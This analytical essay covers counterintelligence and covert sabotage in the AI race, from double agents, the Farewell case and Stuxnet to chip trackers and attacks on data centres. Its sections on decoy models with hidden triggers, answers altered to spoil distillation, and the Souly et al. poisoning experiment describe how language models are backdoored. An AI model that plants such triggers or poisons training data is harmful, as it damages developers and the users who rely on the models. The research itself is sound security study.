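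Begoum would ask four things about any candidate for double agent: whether he has told everything, whether he can keep his access and his nerve, whether the other service trusts him, and whether his handlers can control his communications in both directions. Answering these questions takes interviews, polygraph tests and searches of old files, and the testing continues for as long as the operation does, because the agent may have been working for the other side all along. Running even one double agent takes a great deal of an officer's time, and the agents can be difficult people. Begoum thinks perhaps a majority of the willing ones resemble con men in that they are calm under stress, easily bored, and reliable only while their instructions suit them.

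Once an agency has found a spy, it has to choose between arresting him and using him. Arrest stops the leak, but the foreign service then knows it has lost him and will probably send a replacement, whom the agency may not find. Colin Pascal, who directed operations for an Army counterintelligence unit, argued in remarks collected by the House Intelligence Committee that "every high-profile arrest is a success following failure", and that some arrests give up better options. He has a point, but a spy left in place may go on stealing. An AI lab can lose an unusual amount in a single theft, and one stolen copy of a model's weights could do more harm than years of reports from a double agent would offset.

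An agency that decides to use the spy must give him something to pass on. At first most of it has to be true, because the foreign service will check it and will believe a later lie only from someone whose earlier reports proved accurate. The material must also be something the spy could plausibly know. Begoum warns against leading the foreign service to expect so much that the agency can satisfy it only by giving away too much. He tells officers to record what classified information they hand over and which department cleared it, and to get approval from headquarters before attempting any deception.

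Finally, the agency watches what the foreign service does with the material. The service may ask follow-up questions, send the agent to a new target or drop the subject. The agency cannot rely on the double agent alone to report this, because he may have confessed to the foreign service, which would then be using him to deceive the agency. Begoum therefore describes watching the reaction through a separate operation. This is difficult because the agency needs a second good source after struggling to get the first.

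Charles Faddis, a former CIA officer quoted in the same House collection, welcomed the SECURE Act but asked, "Who will run these ops?" He thought the FBI did not know how to do this work and the CIA had lost its edge. This is one officer's opinion, but if he is right, a new statute would not supply the skill.

### The Double-Cross System

J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that supervised Britain's double agents. He wrote his account in 1945 as an official report, with access to the files, and published it in 1972. He claims that for most of the war Britain "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". MI5, the British domestic security service, says it turned 120 German agents during the war.

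Masterman lists six sources from which Germany could learn about Britain: aerial photographs, intercepted radio traffic, prisoners of war, neutral embassies, older knowledge checked against the newspapers, and agents. Britain controlled only the agents, and only from the fall of France in 1940, when travel from the Continent nearly stopped, until British armies returned to France in 1944.

The Double-Cross System tended to sustain itself. German officers who thought they had a good network in Britain had less reason to build another. When they did send new spies, they often gave them an existing agent to contact in an emergency, and MI5 almost always controlled that agent already. Masterman listed seven aims for the system, starting with controlling the network, then catching new spies and learning about the German service's people, methods and codes, with deception last.

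Britain had to give Germany true information to make this deception work. From January 1941 until May 1945, the Twenty Committee (twenty in Roman numerals is XX, a double cross) met every week to decide what its agents could tell the Germans. MI5 couldn't decide this alone. As Masterman says, it could hardly give the enemy the exact location of an aircraft factory that bombers might hit the following week. The people who knew the agent had to meet with the people who knew the secret and weigh what a release might gain against the harm it would do. They also had to keep the agents from contradicting one another on facts that Germany could check, without letting their reports look suspiciously alike.

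Masterman thought the British had usually sacrificed little to establish double agents, because they established many without revealing anything especially secret. But he also describes a new double agent as a liability for months and often years, and some agents on whom the British spent a great deal yielded nothing.

Besides catching spies, Britain used double agents to deceive Germany. In 1943 the Germans asked an agent codenamed BRONX about British preparations for gas warfare. She gave a glowing account of them and implied that gas would help Britain more than Germany. According to MI5's *World War II*, deception also contributed to the success of the Normandy landings the following year. Germany had other reasons to avoid gas, and the landings depended on much besides deception, so it's hard to say how much the agents affected either outcome.

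There is better evidence that the Germans believed the agents. The British had broken many German ciphers and could read the double agents' reports as German officers passed them to Berlin. According to HistoryNet, these decoded messages were the main reason the British were persuaded by July 1942 that they controlled the whole network. After the war, the Allies checked captured German intelligence records for spies they had missed. Norman Holmes Pearson, a wartime counterespionage officer who wrote the foreword to Masterman's book, says the Allies found no reason to doubt the British claim. German officers had written these messages and records for their own use, which makes them much stronger evidence than a successful deceiver's memoir. Masterman concedes that Berlin also took a few rival sources seriously, including one known as OSTRO.

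Even with these advantages, the British were slow to trust their own success. A man recruited by the German consul in New Orleans had instructions to order late breakfasts at a London hotel until a contact approached him, which suggested that Germany had other agents in the city. So for years the British vetted every message on the assumption that unknown spies could contradict it. Masterman later concluded that this caution had wasted opportunities, since the spies did not exist.

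He also warned his successors against expecting the same luck. Britain was an island with few ways in for an enemy, its opponents were often gullible, and it could read their messages. Before June 1940, he wrote, there had been too much coming and going for anyone to claim control. Early that year, one German had visited England without much difficulty to negotiate the sale of a patent bandage. American AI labs, with their international staff, conferences and constant turnover, are much more like Britain before June 1940 than after it.

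### The Farewell case

The Farewell case is closer to AI theft because it concerned stolen technology. In 1970 the Soviet KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western science and engineering. Its officers abroad were known as Line X, and Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer in Moscow, evaluated the material they collected. In 1980 he offered his services to France through a French businessman he had known in Paris. French intelligence gave him the code name Farewell.

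According to *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), Vetrov chose the DST, France's domestic counterintelligence service, because he thought the KGB had penetrated France's foreign intelligence service. The DST was not equipped to run a spy in Moscow, so it relied first on a businessman and then on a military attaché and his wife, who exchanged shopping baskets with Vetrov in a market. From the spring of 1981, Vetrov supplied about 4,000 pages of documents, and that July President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about them.

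Gus Weiss, an economist on the National Security Council staff, read the documents and was appalled. Weiss recounts in *Duping the Soviets* that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its collection targets. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers in the West and gave more than 100 leads to the people those officers had recruited. They also listed the technology Line X still wanted.

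In January 1982 Weiss suggested to CIA director William Casey that the United States use the list before taking the obvious step of expelling the officers. The United States would let Line X obtain the products it was looking for, in versions that would seem genuine at first but fail later. Weiss thought the plan would work even if a Soviet source revealed it, because the Soviets would then doubt everything Line X had collected.

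Casey and Reagan agreed to the programme, which the CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI ran with help from American companies. Weiss writes that altered computer chips reached Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon contributed misleading information on stealth aircraft and space defence. Oleson, drawing on the newspaper columnist William Safire, adds that engineers designed the chips to pass Soviet quality tests before failing in use.

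The operation deceived an intelligence service, but Weiss called it economic warfare, and much of the damage he claims was to factories. It therefore falls somewhere between strict counterintelligence and covert disruption, and its value as a precedent depends on which part one considers.

Weiss says the programme "had great success, and it was never detected", but he gives no figures for the damage and had proposed the idea himself. Oleson, however, reports that the Soviets came to realise they had been stealing bogus goods and could not tell which equipment was sound. Neither account makes clear how anyone in Washington knew what was happening inside the factories. Vetrov missed a meeting in February 1982, a month after Weiss saw Casey. He had stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park, and the Soviet authorities later discovered his spying and executed him. The CIA still had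 his shopping list, but it had lost its source inside Directorate T before most of the altered products could have arrived, and Weiss mentions no replacement.

The expulsions are easier to confirm because governments carried them out openly. Oleson counts 47 Soviet officials expelled by France and about 150 officers by other countries, and says the KGB hurriedly withdrew another 200. Weiss believed these losses permanently crippled Soviet technology collection. Some officers could have been replaced in time, but the damage was serious. It came from the names Vetrov supplied, so the Western services could have achieved it without altering any chips.

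Secrecy created its own problems. Oleson writes that Casey kept the operation from Congress, from White House officials who favoured better relations with Moscow, and from most of the CIA. Relations with France also suffered. According to Weiss, Mitterrand came to suspect, mistakenly, that Vetrov had been a CIA plant sent to test French loyalty, and dismissed the head of the DST because of it.

### The disputed pipeline explosion

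The most famous part of the story is probably the least reliable. Thomas Reed, who had served on Reagan's National Security Council staff, wrote in a 2004 memoir that the CIA had doctored pipeline-control software that a KGB operative was trying to steal from a Canadian company. The software supposedly ran normally for a few months, then raised the pressure in a Siberian gas pipeline beyond what its welds could bear. Reed called the result "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space".

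Reed was well placed to hear about such an operation, and Weiss wrote in his article, published eight years earlier, that flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline. But Weiss didn't mention software or an explosion, which would be a strange omission from an article celebrating the programme. Safire told the explosion story in a newspaper column in February 2004, shortly before Reed's book came out. His column isn't independent confirmation, because he and Reed had both worked with Weiss, who may have been their source.

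Vasily Pchelintsev, who in 1982 headed the KGB office in the likely region of the explosion, called the story "rubbish". He said in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast* that a pipeline near Tobolsk had exploded that April because builders had failed to weigh it down in marshy ground or allow for changes in temperature. Nobody was hurt, and workers repaired the damage in a day. He has an obvious motive to deny that the CIA fooled his service, but his account is more specific than Reed's about the place, the cause and which city lost its gas.

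Reed and Pchelintsev are unlikely to be describing the same explosion. Reed said the software was set to work normally for four or five months before malfunctioning, and Weiss had proposed the programme only in January, so an explosion in April would have come too soon. Other versions of the story put the explosion in the summer or around Halloween, but Pchelintsev said he knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year.

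Documents have not settled the matter either. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified records, retold Reed's story in Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) but acknowledged that it had found no primary sources or government papers on the explosion. Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict whom Oleson quotes, found no 1982 press reports confirming the explosion and considered the evidence too thin to count as a proven case. A review of Rid's book in Inside Story adds that declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention it, and that experts thought it almost impossible to hide such code in the simple software of the time.

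American agents may well have tampered with pipeline equipment, but the software explosion probably did not happen as Reed described it. It is therefore not an established success, though some people still cite it as one. In *Attacking Big Data*, a Lieber Institute article on whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI, the legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen state as fact that doctored American software caused "a major pipeline disaster".

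### Decoys and controlled insiders at AI labs

The public record contains no well-documented case of an American agency using false research to deceive people trying to steal AI technology, so the argument for doing it rests on analogy. Weiss claimed that the Soviet space shuttle followed a design NASA had rejected. An AI lab might let a foreign service find an altered model or a report on a training method that does not work.

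A model is a poor decoy because the thief can test it. Anyone with suitable chips can run the stolen weights on standard problems, and if the lab also sells access to the genuine model, the thief can put the same questions to both and would recognize a noticeably inferior copy within days. A convincing decoy would have to be close to the real model, which is what the lab was trying to protect. Deception has long required giving the enemy some true secrets, but in Double-Cross the British could release them in small amounts.

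Hidden triggers, which let a model behave normally until a particular word or situation appears, are much harder to find than poor performance. Research that Mahmood cites found them nearly impossible to detect, and attempts to remove them sometimes only hid them better. An altered model could therefore pass testing and still be unsafe to rely on, much like the chips Safire described. But until the trigger was activated, the thief would have a powerful model to use for hacking or for training his own models. If he passed it on, the fault would also affect people who had stolen nothing.

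False research might go undetected for longer than a false model. A method for training a large model can look promising in small trials and then fail at full scale, and a country short of advanced chips could not spare the computing power for many such failures. But a competent lab would first test the method with little computing power, and its researchers would compare the claims with what they already knew. Writing a convincing fake would also take some of the best American researchers away from other work. They would have to keep their colleagues from building on it by mistake, and anyone they warned might reveal the secret.

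Another KGB veteran told The Moscow Times that the service also thoroughly checked its secret purchases. If the altered products did get through, it was because a chip could pass inspection while its defect lay dormant. Software and AI models can also contain dormant defects, but an AI developer can repeat its tests thousands of times at little cost and does not need to build a factory to find out whether a design works.

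Weiss also hoped that a deception would remain useful after it was discovered, because the thieves would distrust everything they had stolen. This is somewhat plausible for hidden triggers, which testing may miss, but a developer could soon regain confidence in a model's ordinary performance by testing it. According to Lohn, Chinese officials already fear such triggers in American models, so a decoy operation might add little to their suspicion.

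Controlled insiders seem more practical. Under Begoum's stake-out method, an agency would enlist a lab employee whose access would interest a foreign service, then wait for that service to approach her. Her first reports might reveal who was recruiting, what they wanted and how they paid. The lab could use this information to protect its other staff even if the operation never progressed to deception.

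Keeping her in place would be harder. The foreign service would expect results, and could compare what she sent with published papers, the released model and reports from any other source in the lab. The Americans could not assume, as the British eventually could, that there was no such source. Somebody would also have to decide every week which of a private company's secrets to hand over, and a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model might not agree with the government about which secrets it could safely give up. The Twenty Committee dealt with similar conflicts, but they were between wartime ministries rather than between the government and a company with shareholders.

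The employee would be a civilian doing work that Begoum considered stressful for professionals. The method also catches only thieves backed by an intelligence service, and Linwei Ding may not have had such backing.

### Tracking smuggled chips

American investigators have used a related technique against chip smugglers, hiding location trackers in shipments of AI servers to see where the shipments go. Reuters revealed the practice in August 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge of it, in a report that Maritime Professional reprinted as *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025). Five other people, all in the server trade, said they knew of trackers in shipments from companies such as Dell and Super Micro, usually hidden in the packaging.

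Two of these people described a 2024 case in which a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. According to the sources, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau is typically involved, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations may take part. Agents sometimes obtain a warrant, which makes it easier to use the results in court, and sometimes rely on administrative approval. They may install a tracker with or without the manufacturer's knowledge.

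These accounts have not been officially confirmed. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations declined to comment, the Commerce Department did not respond, and Dell said it was not aware of such a government initiative. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) repeated the story, citing Reuters. But the accounts come from people in several parts of the trade, and the technique dates back to at least 1985, when customs officers put a tracker in a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment, according to a court decision that Reuters reviewed.

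Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly inspected servers for trackers. In an affidavit from a smuggling prosecution that month, one conspirator tells another to look carefully for a tracker on servers containing Nvidia's H200 chips. Such inspections make trackers less useful against careful smugglers, but each one takes time, and a missed tracker could expose a buyer or a warehouse.

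Tracking borrows the counterintelligence idea of letting a transaction proceed to learn who is behind it, but is otherwise ordinary law enforcement. The target is a smuggling ring, the chips work normally, and investigators can use what they learn in court. If they lose track of a shipment, they may not recover the chips. Reuters could not determine how often investigators had used trackers in chip cases, so it is impossible to say how many smugglers the method has caught for each shipment lost.

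Hiding trackers in shipments may also feed Chinese suspicion of American hardware. In July 2025, before the Reuters report, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over the possibility that its chips contained backdoors allowing remote access or control. Nvidia strongly denied that they did. A tracker is much more limited than a backdoor in a chip, but a customer who finds a tracker in a server may still distrust the hardware.

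### Altered answers to spoil distillation

In distillation, the thief collects answers that the company itself supplies. A company that suspects a customer of copying can close the account, but the copier then knows they have been detected and can open another. The company may do better to leave the account open and make the answers less useful.

Mahmood lists three ways of doing this. Output perturbation means changing the answers, ideally so little that a human reader would hardly notice, but enough that a model trained on them would learn less. Data poisoning here means including false or misleading material that trains flaws into the copying model. Information throttling means revealing less, for instance by withholding the reasoning behind an answer.

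Researchers could test such a method by training one model on normal answers and another on altered ones, then giving both the same tests. They would also need to measure how much worse the altered answers were for ordinary users. Mahmood reports neither measurement, so his list is not evidence that the methods work against a large campaign. He also names no company that has confirmed giving false answers to suspected copiers. His one example is speculation on the internet forum Hacker News that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code inserts fake training data into responses the company flagged as part of illegal distillation.

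The company first has to identify the copier, whose accounts may look like those of honest customers. A customer mistaken for the copier can complain if her account is closed, but if she receives subtly wrong code, she may put it into a product and never learn why the product failed. This is probably the strongest reason for companies to block accounts or limit answers rather than give false ones.

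Copiers can also defend themselves against altered answers. According to OpenAI, as Mahmood quotes it, recent campaigns have used several stages of processing, including "large-scale data cleaning", before training a model on the results. Such cleaning could remove many altered answers. Copiers can often run code or check mathematical results automatically, and they can put the same question to several accounts or to competing companies' models. Essays and legal advice are harder to check because there may be no single right answer. But these checks cost money, so altered answers could reduce the savings from distillation even if copiers eventually found most of them.

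The American companies have one advantage over the CIA of 1982, because Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to download. A company could examine a suspected copy for the mistakes it had planted.

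## Covert disruption of a rival's AI programme

Decoys and altered answers can harm a foreign developer only while it is copying American work. To slow a rival's own research, the United States would have to use covert disruption, which means interfering with the data, training runs, chips, power, cooling and skilled people that the research depends on.

Nobody has published a confirmed case of one state secretly sabotaging another's frontier AI work. The evidence comes instead from experiments on data poisoning, attacks on data centres in two recent wars, and older sabotage of nuclear programmes. It suggests that a covert attack would usually delay a well-run AI programme by days or weeks. The delay is longer when an attack destroys equipment that the victim cannot replace, but such an attack is difficult to carry out in secret.

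### The escalation ladder

The best-known list of options is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the March 2025 paper in which Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang set out MAIM, their thesis of deterrence by sabotage. The paper arranges the methods as a ladder, on which each step does more damage than the last and is harder to hide:

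1. Espionage, to learn what the rival project is doing and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil data, training or equipment.
3. Overt cyberattack, for example on the power or cooling of a data centre, with little effort at concealment.
4. Physical attack on data centres and the infrastructure around them.

Beyond these steps the paper contemplates wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

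In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, sees two uses for the lower steps of the escalation ladder. They give the rival a chance to back down, and they let an attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough before trying a harsher one. Secrecy works against the first use, because a developer that mistakes sabotage for an engineering fault has no reason to back down. An attacker that wants to send a warning therefore has to give up some secrecy.

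The victim may also blame the wrong party. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make attribution harder, because it could imitate the coding style and habits of another country's hackers. Large computer systems often fail for innocent reasons, and a government that expects sabotage may mistake an ordinary breakdown for an attack.

### Data

An attacker could try to corrupt a developer's training data by altering public web pages that the developer is likely to collect. This needs no access to the developer, but American labs collect much of the same material and might collect the altered pages too. The attacker could aim more precisely at the smaller sets of examples that developers use late in training, some of which come from outside contractors, but would need an insider or a break-in to do so.

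The largest published experiments suggest that poisoning takes surprisingly little material. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, aiming to make each model write normally until a trigger phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

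The attack worked on models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The number needed did not rise with model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would become less practical as datasets grew.

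The team found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the total when teaching models other behaviours. They taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and they taught two finished models to comply with harmful requests that the models would otherwise have refused. In one set of these experiments, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

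This is good evidence that hidden triggers are easy to plant, but it does not show that anyone could delay a national AI programme. Souly and colleagues designed the attack to leave a model's ordinary abilities intact, and the poisoned models they tested on standard benchmarks did about as well as clean ones. A developer with such a model has a security problem but still has a working model on schedule. To slow the developer down, an attacker would have to degrade the model's general performance, which developers constantly test for and the experiments did not attempt.

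The experiments also made the attacker's job easier than it would be in practice. The researchers put the documents straight into the training set, but a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. Their models were small compared with frontier models in 2026. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching trigger, and the team did not test whether triggers planted early would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. They acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

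Poisoning might still cause delay by making a government distrust its own model. A government that found one hidden trigger might keep the model out of military systems while engineers searched for others, and since triggers are hard to find, the search could take months. The source of the trigger would be hard to identify among millions of web pages. But the delay begins only when the victim discovers the attack, and it affects the use of that model much more than research on the next one.

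### Training runs

A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for months. An attacker inside the developer's network could try to make the run crash repeatedly, or introduce small errors to make the finished model less capable. Either would take an insider or a deep intrusion, along with good knowledge of how that developer trains its models.

Crashes are obvious and usually quick to fix. Small errors are more dangerous because training runs sometimes give poor results without any sabotage, so the developer might blame its own method. If it then abandoned a good idea, it would lose that idea as well as the training run.

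MIRI doubts that such an attack would go unnoticed for long, because developers closely track a model's performance as it trains. They also regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so after discovering an attack they can resume training from the last good one.

The length of the delay therefore depends mostly on how quickly the developer notices. Suppose a developer plans a 100-day run and saves a checkpoint every six hours, and an attacker begins to corrupt the run on day 40. If the developer needs two days to find the fault and remove the attacker before restarting, it loses those two days and all the training since the last clean checkpoint.

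| When the developer notices | Training it must repeat | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| One day after the tampering begins | Up to 1¼ days | About 3 days |
| Two weeks after the tampering begins | Up to 14¼ days | About 16 days |
| Two weeks after, but nobody can tell which checkpoints are clean | All 54 days | 56 days |
| At the end of the run | Up to 60¼ days | About 62 days |

An attacker gains a great deal if the developer no longer trusts its checkpoints. In this example, a developer that doubts them loses 56 days instead of 16, although the tampering lasted two weeks in both cases. A careful developer would therefore keep its checkpoints where an intruder in the training system could not alter them.

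Repairs may take more than two days, since finding a skilled intruder can take weeks, and each extra day adds a day to the delay. But the developer could make up time by using more chips. If it noticed the disruption after two weeks and used 25 per cent more chips for the rest of the run, the delay would fall from about 16 days to about 4, assuming training sped up in proportion. In practice the gain would be somewhat smaller, and the extra chips would have to come from other work.

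If the developer never noticed the sabotage, it would lose no time on repairs but would release a weaker model than it could have. Its next model might not have the same weakness unless the attacker still had access to the developer's systems.

AI progress also does not depend only on large training runs. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on preventing AI catastrophe, large runs might be relatively easy to sabotage, but an attacker would find it very hard to detect and stop an advance that needed only a little further training of an existing model. The attacker might spend a year getting into the main training cluster while the important work moved elsewhere.

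### Chips and their supply

Chips are harder to replace than a few weeks of lost training. An attacker might try to introduce defects into chips or chipmaking equipment, divert shipments, or damage a factory. It would need access to a manufacturer, supplier or shipping route. The first sign might be an unusual number of failures, but chips in a large cluster fail routinely, so the victim might not notice a modest increase for a while.

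A buyer with several suppliers could replace a bad batch of chips in weeks or months, but one cut off by sanctions might not be able to replace it at all. Damage to a chip factory would take longest to repair, because advanced plants take years to build and depend on machines that few companies make. Sabotaging a factory would also be the most conspicuous method and would affect everyone else who relied on it, including makers of phones and cars.

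The United States already restricts China's chip supply openly through export controls. These need no secret access, and Washington can keep them in place for years. They would also make any sabotage more damaging, because China makes so few advanced chips that it would take much longer than America to recover from the loss of a large data centre.

### Power and cooling

A data centre cannot run for long without electricity or cooling, so an attacker who cut off either could stop the work without touching the chips. The attack might come through the building's control systems, an insider or an off-site substation. The operators would notice at once but might need longer to tell whether the cause was an attack or a fault. They could restore service within hours or days if the equipment survived, but replacing large transformers or cooling plant could take many months.

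After explosions in April 2021 at Natanz, Iran's main uranium-enrichment plant, media accounts suggested that the saboteurs had wanted to cut off its electricity. David Albright, a nuclear analyst who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, thought they had wanted to destroy centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He told The Intercept (2021) that power is easy to restore, but that an abrupt blackout that also disables the backup supply can wreck centrifuges. By contrast, a sudden blackout at an AI data centre erases a training run's progress since its last checkpoint but normally leaves the chips in working order.

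Physical attacks do more lasting damage. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune (2026), and fire-suppression systems caused water damage. More strikes followed over the next few weeks, and Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon expected restoration to take several months.

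In September, Amazon concluded that it could not recover data that customers had stored only at two of the damaged sites. But most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or copying data they could still reach, as Connor Martin recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. These customers were using a general cloud service, unlike a frontier lab in the middle of a training run, but a lab that kept copies of its models in several places could recover in much the same way.

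Russia may find recovery harder. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the strikes as part of a series that appeared to be aimed at Russian AI, while Martin describes them as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. The sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which use American-designed Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Martin expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further, though nobody has yet measured the delay. He thinks they will hardly affect the global competition because Russia was already years behind.

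Both campaigns took place during open wars, and neither attacker could have hoped to pass the damage off as an accident. The campaigns are therefore evidence about the most forceful attacks, whereas a covert operation would have to achieve its results with much less force.

### Skilled people

The mildest way to deprive a rival of skilled people is to hire them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility of changing immigration laws to attract AI experts, and cites efforts after the Cold War to give former Soviet scientists reasons to stay out of nuclear work. A government can recruit this way without secret access. The rival notices the resignations and can respond with better pay or travel restrictions.

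A company might need a year or more to replace a leading researcher, and it might never find someone with the same experience. A country with many AI researchers would recover more easily, because colleagues usually know most of what the departing person knew. Recruiting a researcher away would do the most damage to a small team that had not written down its methods.

Sabotaging equipment can also affect the people who work with it. Engineers who no longer trust their tools check everything twice, and managers may start to suspect loyal staff. Threats or violence against scientists, which Israel has used against Iran's nuclear programme, would be far more serious and raise ethical objections that poaching staff does not.

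### What Stuxnet achieved

Stuxnet is the best-measured example of covert sabotage against a technology programme. It was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and it damaged centrifuges at Natanz in about 2009 and 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors visited Natanz regularly, so there are published figures for the number of centrifuges and the amount of uranium they enriched.

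The nonproliferation group NTI describes the aim of Stuxnet as slowing or halting Iranian enrichment. Ralph Langner, a German security specialist who analysed the code, concluded in late 2010 that its makers had designed it to cause damage gradually. The Iranians would have realised something was wrong after a sudden mass failure, but they might have blamed a steady run of breakages on poor workmanship.

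*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) uses the inspectors' reports to estimate the losses. Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, between 11 and 12 per cent of the plant's earlier peak of 8,692. However, officials close to the IAEA put the normal failure rate of these centrifuges at up to 10 per cent a year, so Iran lost slightly more machines in a few months than it might have expected to lose in a year.

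Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the equipment Stuxnet was written to attack, and they considered whether a bad batch of centrifuges could explain the breakages. But they thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation, given the timing and the match between its code and the Iranian machines.

Estimates of the delay caused by Stuxnet differ widely. The New York Times reported in 2012 that internal estimates in the Obama administration put it at 18 months to two years. Albright's institute said in a February 2011 update, quoted by the newspaper Dawn, that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

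Jones thought in *What Cyber Attack?* (2011) that the worm had achieved practically nothing. He calculated that by early 2011 Iran was making about 90 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month, 60 per cent more than in 2009.

These estimates measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Jones compares Iran's output with its earlier levels, and the increase he found is well supported. But a growing programme might have grown faster without the worm. Albright and colleagues noted that production rose even during the months of heavy breakage, yet remained far below what the centrifuges were supposed to achieve. The official estimate presumably compares actual progress with what officials had expected, but the administration did not publish its reasoning, and it was judging its own operation. Stuxnet probably caused some delay, but it did not stop Iran from accumulating more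 enriched uranium each month.

The losses mattered partly because Iran had trouble obtaining materials. In *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, an article for the US Institute of Peace, Albright and his colleague Andrea Stricker estimated that Iran could build at most 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. About 9,000 were in place and 2,000 more had broken, so Iran was close to its limit unless it could smuggle in more materials. Albright told CBS News that the discovery had damaged the Iranians' confidence. He was probably right, but nobody has measured how much work they lost as a result.

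Stuxnet spread beyond the Natanz plant, and a security company in Belarus identified it in June 2010. By late September, the security firm Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. The worm did little harm to most of these machines because it acted only on particular industrial equipment. But its spread ended the secrecy and allowed specialists around the world to analyse the code. Saboteurs working against an AI programme would face a similar danger, because Chinese and American developers use many of the same software tools.

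The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded from the case that the complexity of such weapons makes attack harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally suppose. He also argued that they add only marginally to the power of strong states over weaker ones. China would be a much harder target than Iran because it has far more engineers and many more places to do the work.

A sabotaged training run is also easier to repair than a hall of broken centrifuges. Iran had to replace each machine it lost, whereas an AI developer can reload a checkpoint onto the same chips. Code that destroyed the chips would be closer to Stuxnet, but MIRI points out that AI hardware varies in design and that many organisations operate it, so one attack would be unlikely to reach most of it. Operators who noticed the damage could also switch off their remaining chips to protect them.

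### Heavy water in Norway

The Allies' sabotage of heavy water during the Second World War had a more favourable target, because the German scientists who wanted heavy water for a nuclear reactor depended on a single plant, at Vemork in occupied Norway. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up its production equipment. The Germans had the plant working again within months. After American bombers attacked it that November, the Germans decided to move the remaining stock to Germany. In February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 14 Norwegian civilians.

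Germany never completed a working reactor, partly because it was short of heavy water. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time for the war and had scaled back its support, so sabotage alone does not explain the failure. Even with only one plant to attack, the Allies needed a year and several operations, two of which were not meaningfully covert because the Germans knew who was bombing them.

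### Why an AI programme can recover

Apart from its supply of advanced chips, an AI programme has few bottlenecks like Vemork. Its most valuable product is the model weights, and a developer that stores copies in several places will still have them if it loses a data centre. Models that Chinese developers release openly have been copied to computers worldwide, including in the United States, so sabotage could not remove them all.

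Wildeford and Delaney note that after an attack, a country could move its training to other facilities and rebuild the ones it had lost. Most large developers also use many of their chips to serve customers, and they could divert some of these to research. That would cost them revenue and annoy their customers, but it would shorten the delay. A country that is already short of chips has less spare capacity to use in this way, which is the strongest reason to think that attacks on Chinese data centres might have lasting effects.

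Knowledge is even harder to destroy. Much of what a developer needs is in published papers, and its researchers remember which of their unpublished methods worked, so a team that lost a model would not have to repeat all the earlier failed experiments. Methods also improve, so developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. A data centre rebuilt after a year could probably train a better model than the one its owners had lost.

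A short delay might matter much more if AI systems took over most AI research. Hendrycks has argued that thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research is the most credible path to superintelligence, and that such an effort would probably take months and be visible enough to disrupt. If progress became that fast, a three-week setback could matter as much as a year's setback does today. But the attacker would also have less time to notice the effort, gain access and act. MIRI adds that some people find it plausible that the process would be too quick for a rival to identify it and respond.

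War games provide a little evidence about the effects of repeated sabotage. MIRI reports that in two exercises about advanced AI, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides kept advancing, but more slowly. MIRI's analyst had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. The analyst admits that the sample is small, and the results depend heavily on the organisers' assumptions about how well sabotage works.

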